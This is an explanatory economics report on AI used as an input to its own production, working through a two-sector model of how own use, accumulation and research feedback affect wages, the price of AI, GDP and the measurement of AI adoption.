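# AI as an Input to Its Own Production: Effects on Wages, Prices, Output and Adoption

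## What it means for AI to produce AI

Most of the economy gets artificial intelligence (AI) as a service that some firms make and others buy. AI companies build and run their models with engineers, researchers, data workers and computers, and their customers use the models to write text, answer enquiries or analyse data. AI produces AI when these services do part of the work of making more AI. This changes what AI costs to make, which affects the wages of people who compete with it, build it or work alongside it.

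Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses Claude to write and review its own code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. People still set the goals. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, puts Claude's share of new code at over 90% by the autumn. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). An AI company can also use an existing model, instead of a paid analyst, to check the examples on which a model trains.

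Linford reports from Anthropic's amended prospectus that the Claude services the company used internally in April 2026 were worth more than its payroll when valued at the prices customers pay. The comparison treats AI and labour as two inputs into one product, as the economic models do. It does not measure how many workers Claude replaced, because customer prices may exceed what the services cost to run and, as Anthropic notes, some of the work would never have been done without Claude.

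### Three kinds of feedback

The phrase "AI produces AI" covers three processes, which differ in what goes back into production.

**Own use** is AI output that the AI sector consumes as an input. When Claude fixes a fault in Anthropic's software, it uses computing time that Anthropic then cannot sell to customers, much as a power station uses some of its own electricity. This input is a flow of services that is used up as the work is done. Suppose that half the cost of making AI is work that AI can do, and that AI does all of it. Delivering one unit to customers then takes half a unit of AI as an input, which itself takes a quarter of a unit, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is 2, so the sector makes two units for every one it delivers. Because the sum is finite, own use can make AI cheaper and raise output, but it does not make output grow year after year if technology does not improve.

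**Accumulation** is the building of machines by machines. The feedback works through a stock, because a machine built this year can still build others next year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, describes such machines as able to self-replicate. In its simplest case, growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If one machine can build 0.2 machines a year, half of that capacity goes into new machines, and 4% of the stock wears out annually, then the stock grows by 6% a year without technical progress. This requires that human labour does not set the cost of the next machine, which is called the self-replication condition.

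**Research feedback** occurs when AI raises the productivity of AI itself. Trammell and Korinek describe this as machines that self-improve. In one of its routine tests, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. An improvement like this lets the same chips and staff produce more AI, and it can be reused. Growth accelerates only if each improvement helps research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

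A one-off 1% gain in productivity has a different effect in each case. With own use, if AI does half the work, the gain lowers the cost of making AI by 1% directly and then again by making the AI used as an input cheaper. The price of AI falls by about 2% relative to the pay of the people AI cannot replace, and then stops falling. With accumulation, a machine that built 0.2 machines a year now builds 0.202, and the stock grows at 6.1% instead of 6% for as long as the technology lasts. With research feedback, the gain also speeds up the search for further gains, and its eventual size depends on how quickly those become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude firmly that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and shrink labour's share of income, but more tentatively that automating research may not do so by itself.

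AI companies mix these processes, and published figures rarely separate them. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An agent that repairs a data pipeline counts as own use, while one that finds a better training method counts as research feedback. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a figure closer to research feedback, though "R&D" also includes a good deal of upkeep.

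### Who makes AI, and who competes with it

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of own use. Its model economy has an AI sector, which produces AI services, and a final-goods sector, which uses labour and AI to produce what people consume. Workers are grouped by role instead of by skill or education.

- *Substitutable labour* does tasks that AI can also do, such as routine coding, customer service, translation or standard data analysis. These workers can take jobs in either sector. A coder may lose work to AI in a bank and find work at an AI company training, validating or deploying it.
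- *Complementary labour* is necessary for making AI and AI cannot replace it. Machine learning engineers, system architects and researchers are the main examples. They too can work in either sector, so a bank and an AI company may compete for the same engineer.
- *Final-goods-specific labour* neither makes AI nor competes with it. Nurses, teachers and many managers belong here; AI may well make them more productive.

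In principle, a fourth group could consist of workers whom AI can replace but who could never help build it. Jackson and Kanik leave this group out because AI simply lowers their wages.

Real workforces do not fit this classification neatly. One engineer's week may include both routine coding and design work that no model can yet do, and the division between them shifts as models improve. The basic model also treats labour as the only input into AI, although AI companies spend heavily on computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4bn, against revenue of $17.0bn in the third quarter. Jackson and Kanik respond that their reasoning extends to any scarce input with other uses, including chips, energy and land. The owners of those inputs would then take part of the gain that goes to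 complementary workers in the model.

### The economics in small numbers

A production function is a rule giving the output that each combination of inputs can yield. Jackson and Kanik write the one for the AI sector as

AI output = A × (substitutable labour)^s × (complementary labour)^c

where A is the productivity of AI and s and c add up to 1. Take s = c = 1/2 and A = 3. One unit of each kind of labour makes 3 units of AI. Four units of substitutable labour with one of complementary labour make 6, so quadrupling one input alone only doubles the output.

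Doubling both inputs doubles the output, from 3 units to 6. Economists call this constant returns to scale. It means a large AI sector has the same cost per unit as a small one, as long as wages are the same.

A function of this multiplicative form is a Cobb-Douglas function, and each exponent is the share of a firm's costs spent on that input. With s = c = 1/2, an AI company with a budget of 100 spends 50 on each kind of labour. If the complementary wage doubles, the company still spends 50 on complementary workers, so it hires half as many.

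The final-goods sector has three inputs, one of which is a sum:

final output = (substitutable labour + AI)^aS × (complementary labour)^aC × (final-goods-specific labour)^aF

The sum in the first bracket is the substitutable bundle. Because labour and AI are added together, they are perfect substitutes, meaning that one replaces the other at a fixed rate. For example, 0.6 units of labour and 0.4 of AI do the same work as 0.2 units of labour and 0.8 of AI. Adoption intensity is the share of the bundle that AI supplies, which is 40% in the first case and 80% in the second. A firm buys whichever is cheaper and uses both only when the price of AI, p, equals the substitutable wage, wS. With own use, the AI sector's function has the same kind of sum in place of substitutable labour alone.

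The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If one input becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, firms use roughly 10% less of it relative to the other when the elasticity is 1, as in any Cobb-Douglas function, and roughly 5% less when it is 0.5. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, since firms switch entirely to the cheaper one at the smallest price difference. In growth theory, 1 is a dividing line because below it the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. Trammell and Korinek place the elasticity between capital and labour today at or below 1.

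A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and quantities at which no firm could raise its profit by choosing differently, every market clears, and each product sells for what it costs to make. For AI that cost is

p = (wS^s × wC^c) / (A × Phi), with Phi = s^s × c^c

where wC is the complementary wage. Jackson and Kanik plot many of their results for an economy with one unit of each kind of labour, aS = aC = aF = 1/3, s = c = 1/2 and a final-sector productivity of 1. Call it the standard example. Without AI, it produces 1 unit of final output and every wage is 1/3. Phi is 1/2, so at A = 1 a unit of AI would cost 2/3 to make, twice the wage of the worker it could replace, and no firm makes any. At A = 2 the cost has come down to 1/3, and AI is on the point of being worth producing (the onset threshold).

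A sector's Domar weight is its sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP), which here is final output. In a competitive economy, the weight gives the percentage rise in GDP from a 1% rise in the sector's productivity. This result is called Hulten's theorem. In the standard example at A = 3, AI sales are about 26% of GDP, so a 1% rise in A adds about 0.26% to GDP. The theorem holds for small changes. As AI spreads, its weight rises, so each further 1% rise in A adds a larger percentage to GDP.

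### When prices settle and quantities do not

An equilibrium consists of prices and quantities. The prices include what a worker earns for an hour of labour and what a unit of AI costs a firm. The quantities include how much each sector produces and which inputs it uses. One can be determined without the other, although economics courses usually present both as determined together, where a supply curve crosses a demand curve.

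Suppose two workshops each need one unit of a task, and their town has one unit of labour and one unit of AI that can do it equally well at the same price. Either workshop can hire all the labour while the other buys all the AI, or each can take half of both. In every case both markets clear, each workshop pays and produces the same amount, and nobody's income changes. The allocation can therefore be indeterminate even when the price is determinate. Prices can also be indeterminate when the allocation is determinate. If a town has equal numbers of left and right gloves and a pair sells for 10, all the gloves find buyers whether the left one costs 2 and the right one 8 or the other way round.

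Jackson and Kanik study the case where AI can replace labour in both the AI sector and the final-goods sector. They find that at any level of productivity where both AI and labour are in use, wages, prices and output each take a single value, but many combinations of AI adoption in the two sectors are consistent with those values. Economists call this "multiple equilibria", and they use the same term for economies that could settle at different levels of income. The difference matters to workers because only in the second case could the same technology lead to different wages.

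### AI from inside or outside the economy

Many models leave out who makes AI and treat it as coming from outside the economy, either as a stock of capital or as an import with a given price. In one recent example, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI capital replaces labour at a given level of output, yet more of it raises the real wage because it also makes the remaining labour more productive. In Jackson and Kanik's economy, the substitutable wage falls as AI spreads. The origin of AI alone does not explain this difference, because adding capital also lowers the routine wage in a 2003 model by Autor, Levy and Murnane, on which Jackson and Kanik build, where capital comes from outside and is a perfect substitute for routine labour. Producing AI inside the economy most clearly affects complementary workers. If they could work only in the final-goods sector, they would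 earn a fixed share of GDP, as final-goods-specific workers do. Because the AI sector also needs them, final-goods firms have to match the wage it offers, and complementary workers' wage rises faster than GDP while AI is replacing substitutable labour.

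## Thresholds and wages when AI is made by people

In Jackson and Kanik's baseline economy, people do all the work of making AI, and AI takes over substitutable tasks only in the final-goods sector. Both sectors have the Cobb-Douglas production functions given earlier. The exponents on the two kinds of labour that make AI are s and c. In final production, the exponents are aS for the substitutable bundle, aC for complementary labour and aF for final-goods-specific labour.

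Substitutable and complementary workers move freely between the two sectors, so each group earns the same wage in both. The final good has a price of 1, so a wage of 0.3 buys 0.3 units of it. Jackson and Kanik raise A while holding everything else constant, and solve for wages, prices and output at each level.

### How the price of AI sets the wage gap

Suppose an AI company has a budget B. It spends s × B on substitutable workers and c × B on complementary workers, which pays for sB/wS units of substitutable labour and cB/wC units of complementary labour. Putting these amounts into the AI sector's production function gives an output of A × Phi × B / (wS^s × wC^c). Dividing the budget by the output gives the competitive price of AI:

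p = (wS^s × wC^c) / (A × Phi)

While final-goods firms use both AI and substitutable labour, the two must cost the same:

p = wS

This equality holds over a whole range of A because wages adjust. If AI were slightly cheaper than labour, every firm would want to replace its substitutable workers, who would then have to accept lower pay to find jobs. Writing wS for p in the cost equation gives wS = wS^s × wC^c / (A × Phi). Dividing both sides by wS^s, and using the fact that 1 − s = c, leaves wS^c = wC^c / (A × Phi), and so

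wC/wS = (A × Phi)^(1/c)

In the standard example, the ratio of the complementary wage to the substitutable wage is (A/2)^2, so a 1% rise in A widens the gap by about 2%. The rise first lowers the cost of AI by 1% relative to the complementary wage. Substitutable workers compete with AI, so their pay also falls by 1%. Their pay is half the cost of making AI, so AI becomes another 0.5% cheaper and their pay falls by another 0.5%. The reductions of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%.

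Other models also link workers' pay to the cost of the technology that competes with them. Brito's *Automation does not kill jobs it increases inequality* describes an economy where capital takes over tasks from the bottom 90% of workers. Their wages follow the marginal cost of automation, while highly skilled workers' wages and capital's share of income grow. Jackson and Kanik's baseline, by contrast, has no owners of capital, and the cost of AI depends on what its makers earn.

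The price of AI affects every worker AI can replace, including those whose employers buy none, because they can all apply for the same jobs. Jackson and Kanik (2019), in *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*, likewise found that technology that replaces labour affects workers far beyond the production chains that adopt it.

This can happen while the AI sector is still small. At A = 2.1 in the standard example, AI sales are about 3% of GDP, and the AI sector employs about 5% of the workers in each of the two groups that can make AI. Substitutable workers already earn 5% less than they did before AI, although GDP has risen by less than 0.1%.

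### Where the transition begins and ends

Before AI is worth producing, everyone works in the final-goods sector. Substitutable workers as a group receive a share aS of GDP, and complementary workers a share aC. Dividing each share by the supply of that kind of labour gives a wage ratio wC/wS of (LS × aC)/(LC × aS). Firms start to make AI when A is high enough for (A × Phi)^(1/c) to equal this ratio. Solving for A gives the onset threshold:

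A* = (1/Phi) × [LS × aC / (LC × aS)]^c

The transition ends when AI supplies the whole substitutable bundle in the final-goods sector. Final-goods firms then spend a share aS of GDP on AI, and the AI sector pays a fraction s of this to substitutable workers and a fraction c to complementary workers. Complementary workers also receive their usual share aC from final-goods firms. The wage ratio implied by these payments gives the completion threshold:

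A** = (1/Phi) × [LS × (aS × c + aC) / (LC × aS × s)]^c

In the standard example, the wage ratio is 1 at the onset and 3 at completion, so A* = 2 and A** = 2√3, or about 3.46.

Below A*, progress in AI has no effect on wages or output because nobody produces AI. Above A*, both kinds of worker start to move into the AI sector. At A = 3, the cheapest way to make a unit of AI takes half a unit of substitutable labour and 0.22 units of complementary labour. The final-goods sector gives up this labour and gets a full unit of AI in return, so its substitutable bundle grows by half a unit and its complementary labour falls by 0.22 units.

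By this point the AI sector makes 1.25 units of AI and employs 62.5% of substitutable workers and 28% of complementary workers. AI supplies 77% of the final-goods sector's substitutable bundle, which has grown from 1 unit to 1.625. At A**, AI output reaches 2 units, and the AI sector employs all substitutable workers and a third of complementary workers. The share of complementary workers in the AI sector stays at a third as A rises further.

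Neither threshold depends on productivity in the final-goods sector. A 10% improvement there raises GDP and every wage by 10% but does not hasten the onset of AI. Jackson and Kanik drew a similar contrast in their 2019 paper, where better goods that complement labour raise productivity but do not change relative wages.

The ratio of the two thresholds measures how much progress the transition takes:

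A**/A* = [(aS × c + aC) / (s × aC)]^c

In the standard example the ratio is √3, so AI productivity has to rise by 73% between onset and completion. The ratio depends heavily on who makes AI. If substitutable workers account for only a tenth of the cost of AI, with the other numbers unchanged, productivity must rise about 14-fold. If they account for nine tenths, a 2% rise is enough. An AI sector that needs few substitutable workers has few jobs for those who would leave final production, so many of them stay and compete with ever cheaper AI.

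At one extreme, s = 0 and only complementary workers make AI. Phi is then 1, the wage ratio wC/wS is A, and the onset threshold in an otherwise standard economy is A* = 1. There is no completion threshold, because substitutable workers can work only in the final-goods sector. They accept whatever wage keeps them competitive with AI, so firms continue to employ them. Their wage is 0.121 at A = 6 and keeps falling towards zero as A rises. Complementary workers also come to earn more than final-goods-specific workers, but always less than twice as much.

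Jackson and Kanik find that GDP is at first higher in this economy, where s = 0, than in the standard example, because AI comes into use earlier. The standard example overtakes it at around A = 4, as substitutable workers help to produce AI. However, the same A does not represent the same technology in the two economies. At A = 1, making a unit of AI takes one complementary worker if s = 0, but one worker of each kind in the standard example. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that putting displaced workers to use raises output than it is for the particular value of A at which the standard example overtakes.

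At the other extreme, c = 0 and only substitutable workers make AI. A unit of AI then costs wS/A, which is less than the wage once A exceeds 1, so the whole economy switches to AI at A = 1. Every substitutable worker moves to the AI sector, where an hour of work yields A units of the task instead of one. Nobody's wage falls, and substitutable workers as a group still receive a share aS of rising GDP. Their losses in the general case therefore depend on AI also needing labour that it cannot replace.

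### What each group earns

Let E be AI sales as a share of GDP, which is also the sector's Domar weight. Out of the share aS that final-goods firms spend on the substitutable bundle, E goes to AI companies and aS − E directly to substitutable workers. The AI companies pay s × E to their own substitutable workers, which brings the group's total to aS − c × E. The remaining c × E goes to complementary workers. With LF as the supply of final-goods-specific labour, the wages are

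wS = GDP × (aS − c × E) / LS

wC = GDP × (aC + c × E) / LC

wF = GDP × aF / LF

E is zero before the onset, rises throughout the transition and equals aS from the completion threshold onwards. In the standard example, substitutable and complementary workers together always receive two thirds of GDP. At A = 3 the wage ratio is 2.25, so substitutable workers receive 20.5% of GDP and complementary workers receive 46.2%, which makes E 25.6%.

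The level of GDP is determined by the condition that the final good must cost 1. In the standard example, this means that 27 × wS × wC × wF = 1 while firms use both AI and labour. At A = 3, GDP is 1.055.

| AI productivity (A) | AI sales as % of GDP | GDP | wS | wC | wF | wC/wS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 14.6 | 1.017 | 0.264 | 0.413 | 0.339 | 1.56 |
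| 3 | 25.6 | 1.055 | 0.216 | 0.487 | 0.352 | 2.25 |
| 3.46 | 33.3 | 1.101 | 0.183 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 1.322 | 0.220 | 0.661 | 0.441 | 3.00 |

The wage of final-goods-specific workers tracks GDP exactly because the Cobb-Douglas form keeps their share of GDP constant. Jackson and Kanik note that with another elasticity of substitution, AI would still raise these workers' wage, but the wage would not move one for one with output.

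Complementary workers do better because final-goods firms have more of the substitutable bundle to combine with their labour, while AI companies are hiring them away. At A = 3, a further 1% rise in A raises their wage by about 0.87% and GDP by 0.26%.

The same 1% rise lowers the substitutable wage by about 1.13%. This wage falls because the final good always sells at cost and the final-goods sector itself has not become more productive. When firms pay more for complementary and final-goods-specific labour, they must therefore pay less for the substitutable bundle, whose price during the transition is the substitutable wage. The AI sector's demand for substitutable workers slows the fall but cannot reverse it, since only a fraction s of what firms spend on AI goes to these workers.

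The wage of substitutable workers is lowest at the completion threshold, at about 0.183, or 45% below its level before AI. From that point on, they all make AI and no longer compete with it for jobs in final production, so the price of AI can fall without lowering their wage. At A = 6, a unit of AI costs 0.127 while a unit of substitutable labour earns 0.220. AI sales are now a constant third of GDP, and substitutable workers receive half of that revenue, so their wage rises in line with GDP.

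The recovery is slow. Substitutable workers' share of GDP has fallen from a third to a sixth, so GDP has to double before they earn 0.333 again. This happens at A = 20.8, six times the completion threshold.

GDP rises because the economy could still produce 1 unit with its old methods, and competitive firms adopt AI only where it yields more than that. All income goes to workers, so the other two groups together gain more than substitutable workers lose. At A = 3, substitutable workers have lost 0.117, while complementary workers have gained 0.154 and final-goods-specific workers 0.018, for a net gain of 0.055. A 24% tax on complementary wages would be enough to restore the substitutable wage to 0.333, and complementary workers would keep 0.370, still more than before AI. The tax does not reduce output in this economy because people work the same amount whatever they earn.

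### Why retraining leaves the wage gap unchanged

The formula for the wage gap, (A × Phi)^(1/c), contains neither LS nor LC. Jackson and Kanik call this labour-supply invariance. Suppose that at A = 3 a tenth of the substitutable workers in the standard example retrain as complementary workers, so that LS falls to 0.9 and LC rises to 1.1. The wage gap does not change. Before AI, the same shift would lower wC/wS from 1 to 0.82, because substitutable workers would become scarcer and complementary workers more plentiful.

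During the transition, the ratio of the complementary wage to the substitutable wage stays at 2.25. Substitutable labour cannot become more expensive than AI, because final-goods firms would buy more AI instead. The additional complementary workers make this possible by raising AI output from 1.25 to about 1.58. The complementary wage falls slightly, from 0.487 to 0.481, which makes AI cheaper and lowers the substitutable wage from 0.216 to 0.214. GDP grows by about 2.5%, and final-goods-specific workers gain in proportion because they work with more of the other inputs.

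Retraining still more than doubles the pay of the people who do it, but it doesn't raise the pay of workers who remain in substitutable jobs. A policy of making those workers scarcer therefore fails to narrow the pay gap during the transition.

The invariance holds only between the two thresholds, and retraining moves both of them. They fall in the same proportion when LS falls relative to LC. If more than a seventh of substitutable workers retrain at A = 3, the completion threshold drops below 3 and the transition is over. Further retraining then narrows the gap.

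The result does not rely on the Cobb-Douglas form. It needs only constant returns in the AI sector, so that the cost of AI depends on the two wages and A, and perfect substitution in final production, so that p = wS. Jackson and Kanik check this with a production function that allows any constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two kinds of labour that make AI:

wC/wS = [(A^(1−σ) − s^σ) / c^σ]^(1/(1−σ))

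Labour supplies again do not affect the wage gap, which again widens as A rises. With the other numbers of the standard example, the transition starts at A = 2 for any elasticity σ. At A = 2.5, the wage ratio is 1.53 if σ is 0.5, 1.56 if σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and 1.67 if σ is 2. The elasticity has more effect on the length of the transition, which ends at about A = 5.8 if σ is 0.5, 3.5 if σ is 1 and 2.7 if σ is 2. AI companies absorb displaced workers sooner when they can easily replace complementary labour with substitutable labour.

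Some historical evidence suggests that technology can offset a change in labour supply. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the bracero programme for Mexican farm workers, partly in the hope of improving conditions for American ones. Almost half a million Mexican workers lost access to US farms. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states by how much they had depended on these workers and found no detectable effect on the labour market. They could also rule out the wage increase that standard theory predicts when technology stays the same. They report that farms adopted less labour-intensive methods and changed which crops they grew.

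This supports the mechanism but does not directly test the AI model. The farms could buy machinery from elsewhere, and the study concerns farm workers' wages, whereas Jackson and Kanik's result concerns the wage gap between two groups, one of which builds the technology.

### What the baseline assumes

In the model, the supply of each kind of labour is constant and every worker has a job, so substitutable workers are harmed only through lower pay. If a minimum wage or long contracts kept wages from falling, some of these workers would be unemployed instead. If low pay led some of them to give up work, the wage gap during the transition would stay the same, but GDP would be smaller. Workers also move freely between sectors. In the standard example, a customer service worker takes a job at an AI company as soon as final-goods firms buy AI, without training or a job search. The model leaves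 out new products and occupations created by AI, which Jackson and Kanik say could absorb more workers.

The baseline model includes no capital or computing power. Adding chips would leave p = wS in place, so substitutable workers would still earn what competing AI costs. But the simple formula for the wage gap would no longer hold, because the cost of AI would also depend on the price of chips. Retraining could then change the gap if it raised demand for chips and made them more expensive. The result that labour supply does not affect the wage gap is therefore less secure than the link between the substitutable wage and the price of AI.

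Competition matters as well, since a monopolist would charge more than AI costs to make.

The model takes AI productivity, A, as given, unaffected by wages, profits or research. The thresholds are therefore levels of A, and the model does not predict when A will reach them. The 73% rise between them in the standard example would take almost six years if A grew by 10% a year, but less than ten months if it doubled every year. Workers would have far less time to adjust in the second case, and the model leaves out the difficulty of adjusting.

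Finally, the baseline assumes that people do every substitutable task in the AI sector. The completion threshold depends on this assumption because displaced workers find jobs in that sector. An AI company that uses its own models to write code and check data is already using AI for some of those jobs.

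## AI replacing labour in AI production, and the many possible adoption intensities

Jackson and Kanik extend their baseline by letting AI do substitutable work in the AI sector too. The sector's production function becomes

AI output = A × (substitutable labour + AI)^s × (complementary labour)^c

The AI in the bracket is own use, meaning the AI that the AI sector uses in its own production. The bracket as a whole is the sector's bundle of substitutable inputs. Nothing else in the economy changes.

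The extended economy has two adoption intensities. Ef is AI's share of the substitutable bundle in the final-goods sector, and Ea is its share in the AI sector. Ea is zero in the baseline. In the extended economy, it can range from 0%, where people do all the routine coding and data checking at AI companies, to 100%, where AI does all of it.

Jackson and Kanik find that using AI to produce AI has no effect on the price of AI, on wages or on GDP until A reaches the completion threshold, A**. The lack of a price effect below the threshold may be surprising, since better AI would seem to lower the cost of making more AI.

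### Why own use saves nothing during the transition

As long as the economy uses both AI and substitutable labour, the two must cost the same, so p = wS as in the baseline. This is true even if AI companies employ no substitutable workers, because final-goods firms still choose between AI and labour.

An AI company then pays the same for substitutable work whether a person or a model does it. In the standard example at A = 3, making a unit of AI takes half a unit of substitutable work and 0.22 units of complementary labour. The work and the labour cost 0.108 each, for a total of 0.216, which is the price of AI. Replacing the people who do the substitutable work with AI does not change this total. The formula for the cost of AI is therefore unchanged, and combining it with p = wS gives the same wage ratio, (A × Phi)^(1/c).

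The feedback from AI companies using their own models does not widen the gap further, because the baseline already has a feedback of the same size. The pay of the people who do this work falls with the price of AI, so an AI company staffed by people saves as much from lower wages as one using its own models saves from cheaper AI.

The onset threshold, A*, does not move either. In the standard example at A = 1.9, people can make a unit of AI for about 5% more than the wage of the worker it would replace. If AI companies used AI for the substitutable half of the work, a unit would cost about 11% more than that wage, because the AI costs more than the people it replaces. At A = 2 both methods cost exactly as much as the worker, so using AI to make AI saves nothing. Jackson and Kanik give a shorter explanation, which is that AI output is zero at the onset, so there is no AI to use as an input.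 The cost comparison also shows why AI companies could not bring the onset forward by making AI for themselves.

### How much AI the economy makes

Let Ya be the total output of AI, including what the AI sector uses itself, and let Zf and Za be the sizes of the substitutable bundles in the final-goods sector and the AI sector. AI companies spend a share s of their revenue on their bundle. A unit of the bundle costs as much as a unit of AI, so Za = s × Ya.

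AI companies use Ea × Za units of AI, which equals s × Ea × Ya. Final-goods firms use Ef × Zf units. Because all AI goes to one sector or the other,

Ya = s × Ea × Ya + Ef × Zf

Subtracting the first term from both sides and dividing by Zf gives a ratio that Jackson and Kanik call K:

K = Ya / Zf = Ef / (1 − s × Ea)

K is total AI output relative to the final-goods sector's substitutable bundle. The factor 1/(1 − s × Ea) is the number of units that AI companies make for each unit they deliver to final-goods firms. It is 1 when AI companies use none of their own AI, and 2 with full own use and s = 1/2.

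K determines how the two groups that can make AI share their income. Final-goods firms spend aS × GDP on their bundle, so total AI output is worth K × aS × GDP, and the AI sector's Domar weight is K × aS. Final-goods firms pay complementary workers aC × GDP, and AI companies pay them a fraction c of the value of AI output.

The income of substitutable workers takes one more step. The two sectors together spend aS × GDP + s × K × aS × GDP on their bundles. Of this, K × aS × GDP pays for AI and the rest pays for labour. Since 1 − s = c, substitutable workers receive aS × (1 − c × K) × GDP. Dividing each group's income by its labour supply gives the wage ratio:

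wC/wS = (LS/LC) × (aC + c × K × aS) / (aS × (1 − c × K))

Competition in the AI market has already set this ratio at (A × Phi)^(1/c). Call that value R. Solving for K gives

K = (R × aS × LC − aC × LS) / (aS × c × (R × LC + LS))

In the standard example, this simplifies to K = 2 × (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = (A/2)^2. K is 0 at the onset and 1 at the completion threshold. At A = 3, R is 2.25 and K is 0.769.

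The solution for K contains neither Ef nor Ea. It is the same as the solution for the final-goods sector's adoption intensity in the baseline, where Ea is zero and K equals Ef. The AI sector's Domar weight, K × aS, is therefore the same with and without own use, and so are the incomes that depend on it. GDP is also the same, because the final good must still cost 1. Jackson and Kanik therefore describe the two economies as observationally equivalent in all aggregate outcomes between A* and A**.

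Retraining therefore still leaves the wage gap unchanged between the thresholds, whichever jobs AI does inside AI companies.

### One set of wages, many allocations

With K at 0.769, the two adoption intensities in the standard example must satisfy

Ef = 0.769 × (1 − Ea/2)

This is a straight line, and every point on it is an equilibrium. The table gives its two ends and its midpoint.

| Standard example at A = 3 | No own use | Midpoint | Full own use |
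|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption intensity in the AI sector (Ea) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Adoption intensity in final goods (Ef) | 76.9% | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| Substitutable workers in the AI sector | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Substitutable workers in final goods | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 1 |
| AI used by AI companies | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| AI sold to final-goods firms | 1.25 | 0.9375 | 0.625 |
| Total AI output | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
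| Complementary workers in the AI sector | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| wS (and the price of AI) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| wC | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| wF | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| GDP | 1.055 | 1.055 | 1.055 |

AI companies move from no own use to full own use by replacing all 0.625 units of their substitutable labour with AI. They then have 0.625 units less AI to sell, which final-goods firms replace by hiring the workers who left the AI companies. A coder might leave an AI company for a bank, while the bank gives up a coding service that the AI company now uses itself. The AI sector's bundle still contains 0.625 units and the final-goods sector's still contains 1.625, so both sectors produce as much as before at the same cost.

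Every equilibrium therefore has the same wages, price of AI, GDP, total AI output and division of complementary workers between the sectors. AI's share of all substitutable work is also the same, at 1.25 units out of 2.25, or 55.6%. The equilibria differ only in how substitutable workers are divided between the sectors and how much AI the final-goods firms buy.

The model doesn't favour any particular allocation, since every firm is indifferent between AI and labour. Jackson and Kanik plot the case where both sectors have the same adoption intensity, which is 55.6% at A = 3. That choice affects only the adoption curves before A**, and the wage and GDP curves would be the same under any other allocation. In a real economy, small differences in cost or quality could determine the allocation. Beyond A**, AI companies have to use some of their own output, and this use begins to affect wages and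 GDP.

Before A reaches A**, an AI company that replaces its routine coders with its own models does not lower their pay. At A = 3, AI companies may employ 62.5% of all substitutable workers or none of them, and the wage is 0.216 in either case. The wage falls when A rises. Before A**, a law prohibiting AI companies from using their own models would likewise only change who employs whom. Both conclusions depend on the baseline's assumption that workers move freely between sectors.

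The staffing of AI companies is also a poor guide to their technology. They employ only complementary workers both under full own use and when s = 0, but the effects on wages differ. When s = 0, making AI involves no substitutable work, and a 1% rise in A widens the wage gap by 1%. Under full own use with s = 1/2, AI does work that people could do, and the same rise widens the gap by 2%.

Own use also qualifies Jackson and Kanik's 2019 finding, from a model with many sectors, that automation makes the production network denser and increases the influence of automation-goods producers and their suppliers. When the AI sector uses its own output, its influence on GDP is still determinate, but the links that carry this influence are not. At A = 3, the sector may sell all its output to final-goods firms or use half of it in its own production.

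### What adoption surveys can show

Suppose statisticians could measure Ef exactly in the standard example and found it to be 50%, meaning that AI supplies half of the substitutable bundle in final production. Wages and GDP would still depend on how much AI companies use their own AI. If they use none, K is 0.5 and A is about 2.58. Substitutable workers earn 23% less than before AI, and GDP is 2% higher. If AI does all the substitutable work at AI companies, K is 1 and the economy has already reached A**, about 3.46. Substitutable workers then earn 45% less than before AI, and GDP is 10% higher.

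Adoption by final-goods firms could fall while AI improves. Suppose that A rises from 2.58 to 3 while AI companies go from no use of their own AI to full use. Ef then drops from 50% to 38.5%, and final-goods firms buy slightly less AI. Someone who followed only these firms might conclude that AI use was declining, although the substitutable wage would have fallen from 0.255 to 0.216.

Since Ea lies between 0 and 1, K must be at least Ef and at most Ef/(1 − s). When s = 1/2, the economy can be at most twice as far along, measured by K, as adoption in final production suggests. The range is much wider if AI can do nearly all the work of making AI. With s = 0.9, an Ef of 10% is consistent with any K from 0.1 to the completion threshold.

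Most surveys count the firms that use AI instead of measuring how much work it does. The U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and 19.8% said yes in the round that ended on 3 May 2026 (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A firm that uses AI to draft one advertisement gives the same answer as a firm that uses it for all its coding.

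The result also depends on the question's wording. Until November 2025, the question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services, and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025. The Bureau then extended it to any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) puts the figure for these firms at about 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October, calculated from the Bureau's data. Some of the rise up to February may reflect greater use of AI, but the two series are not comparable.

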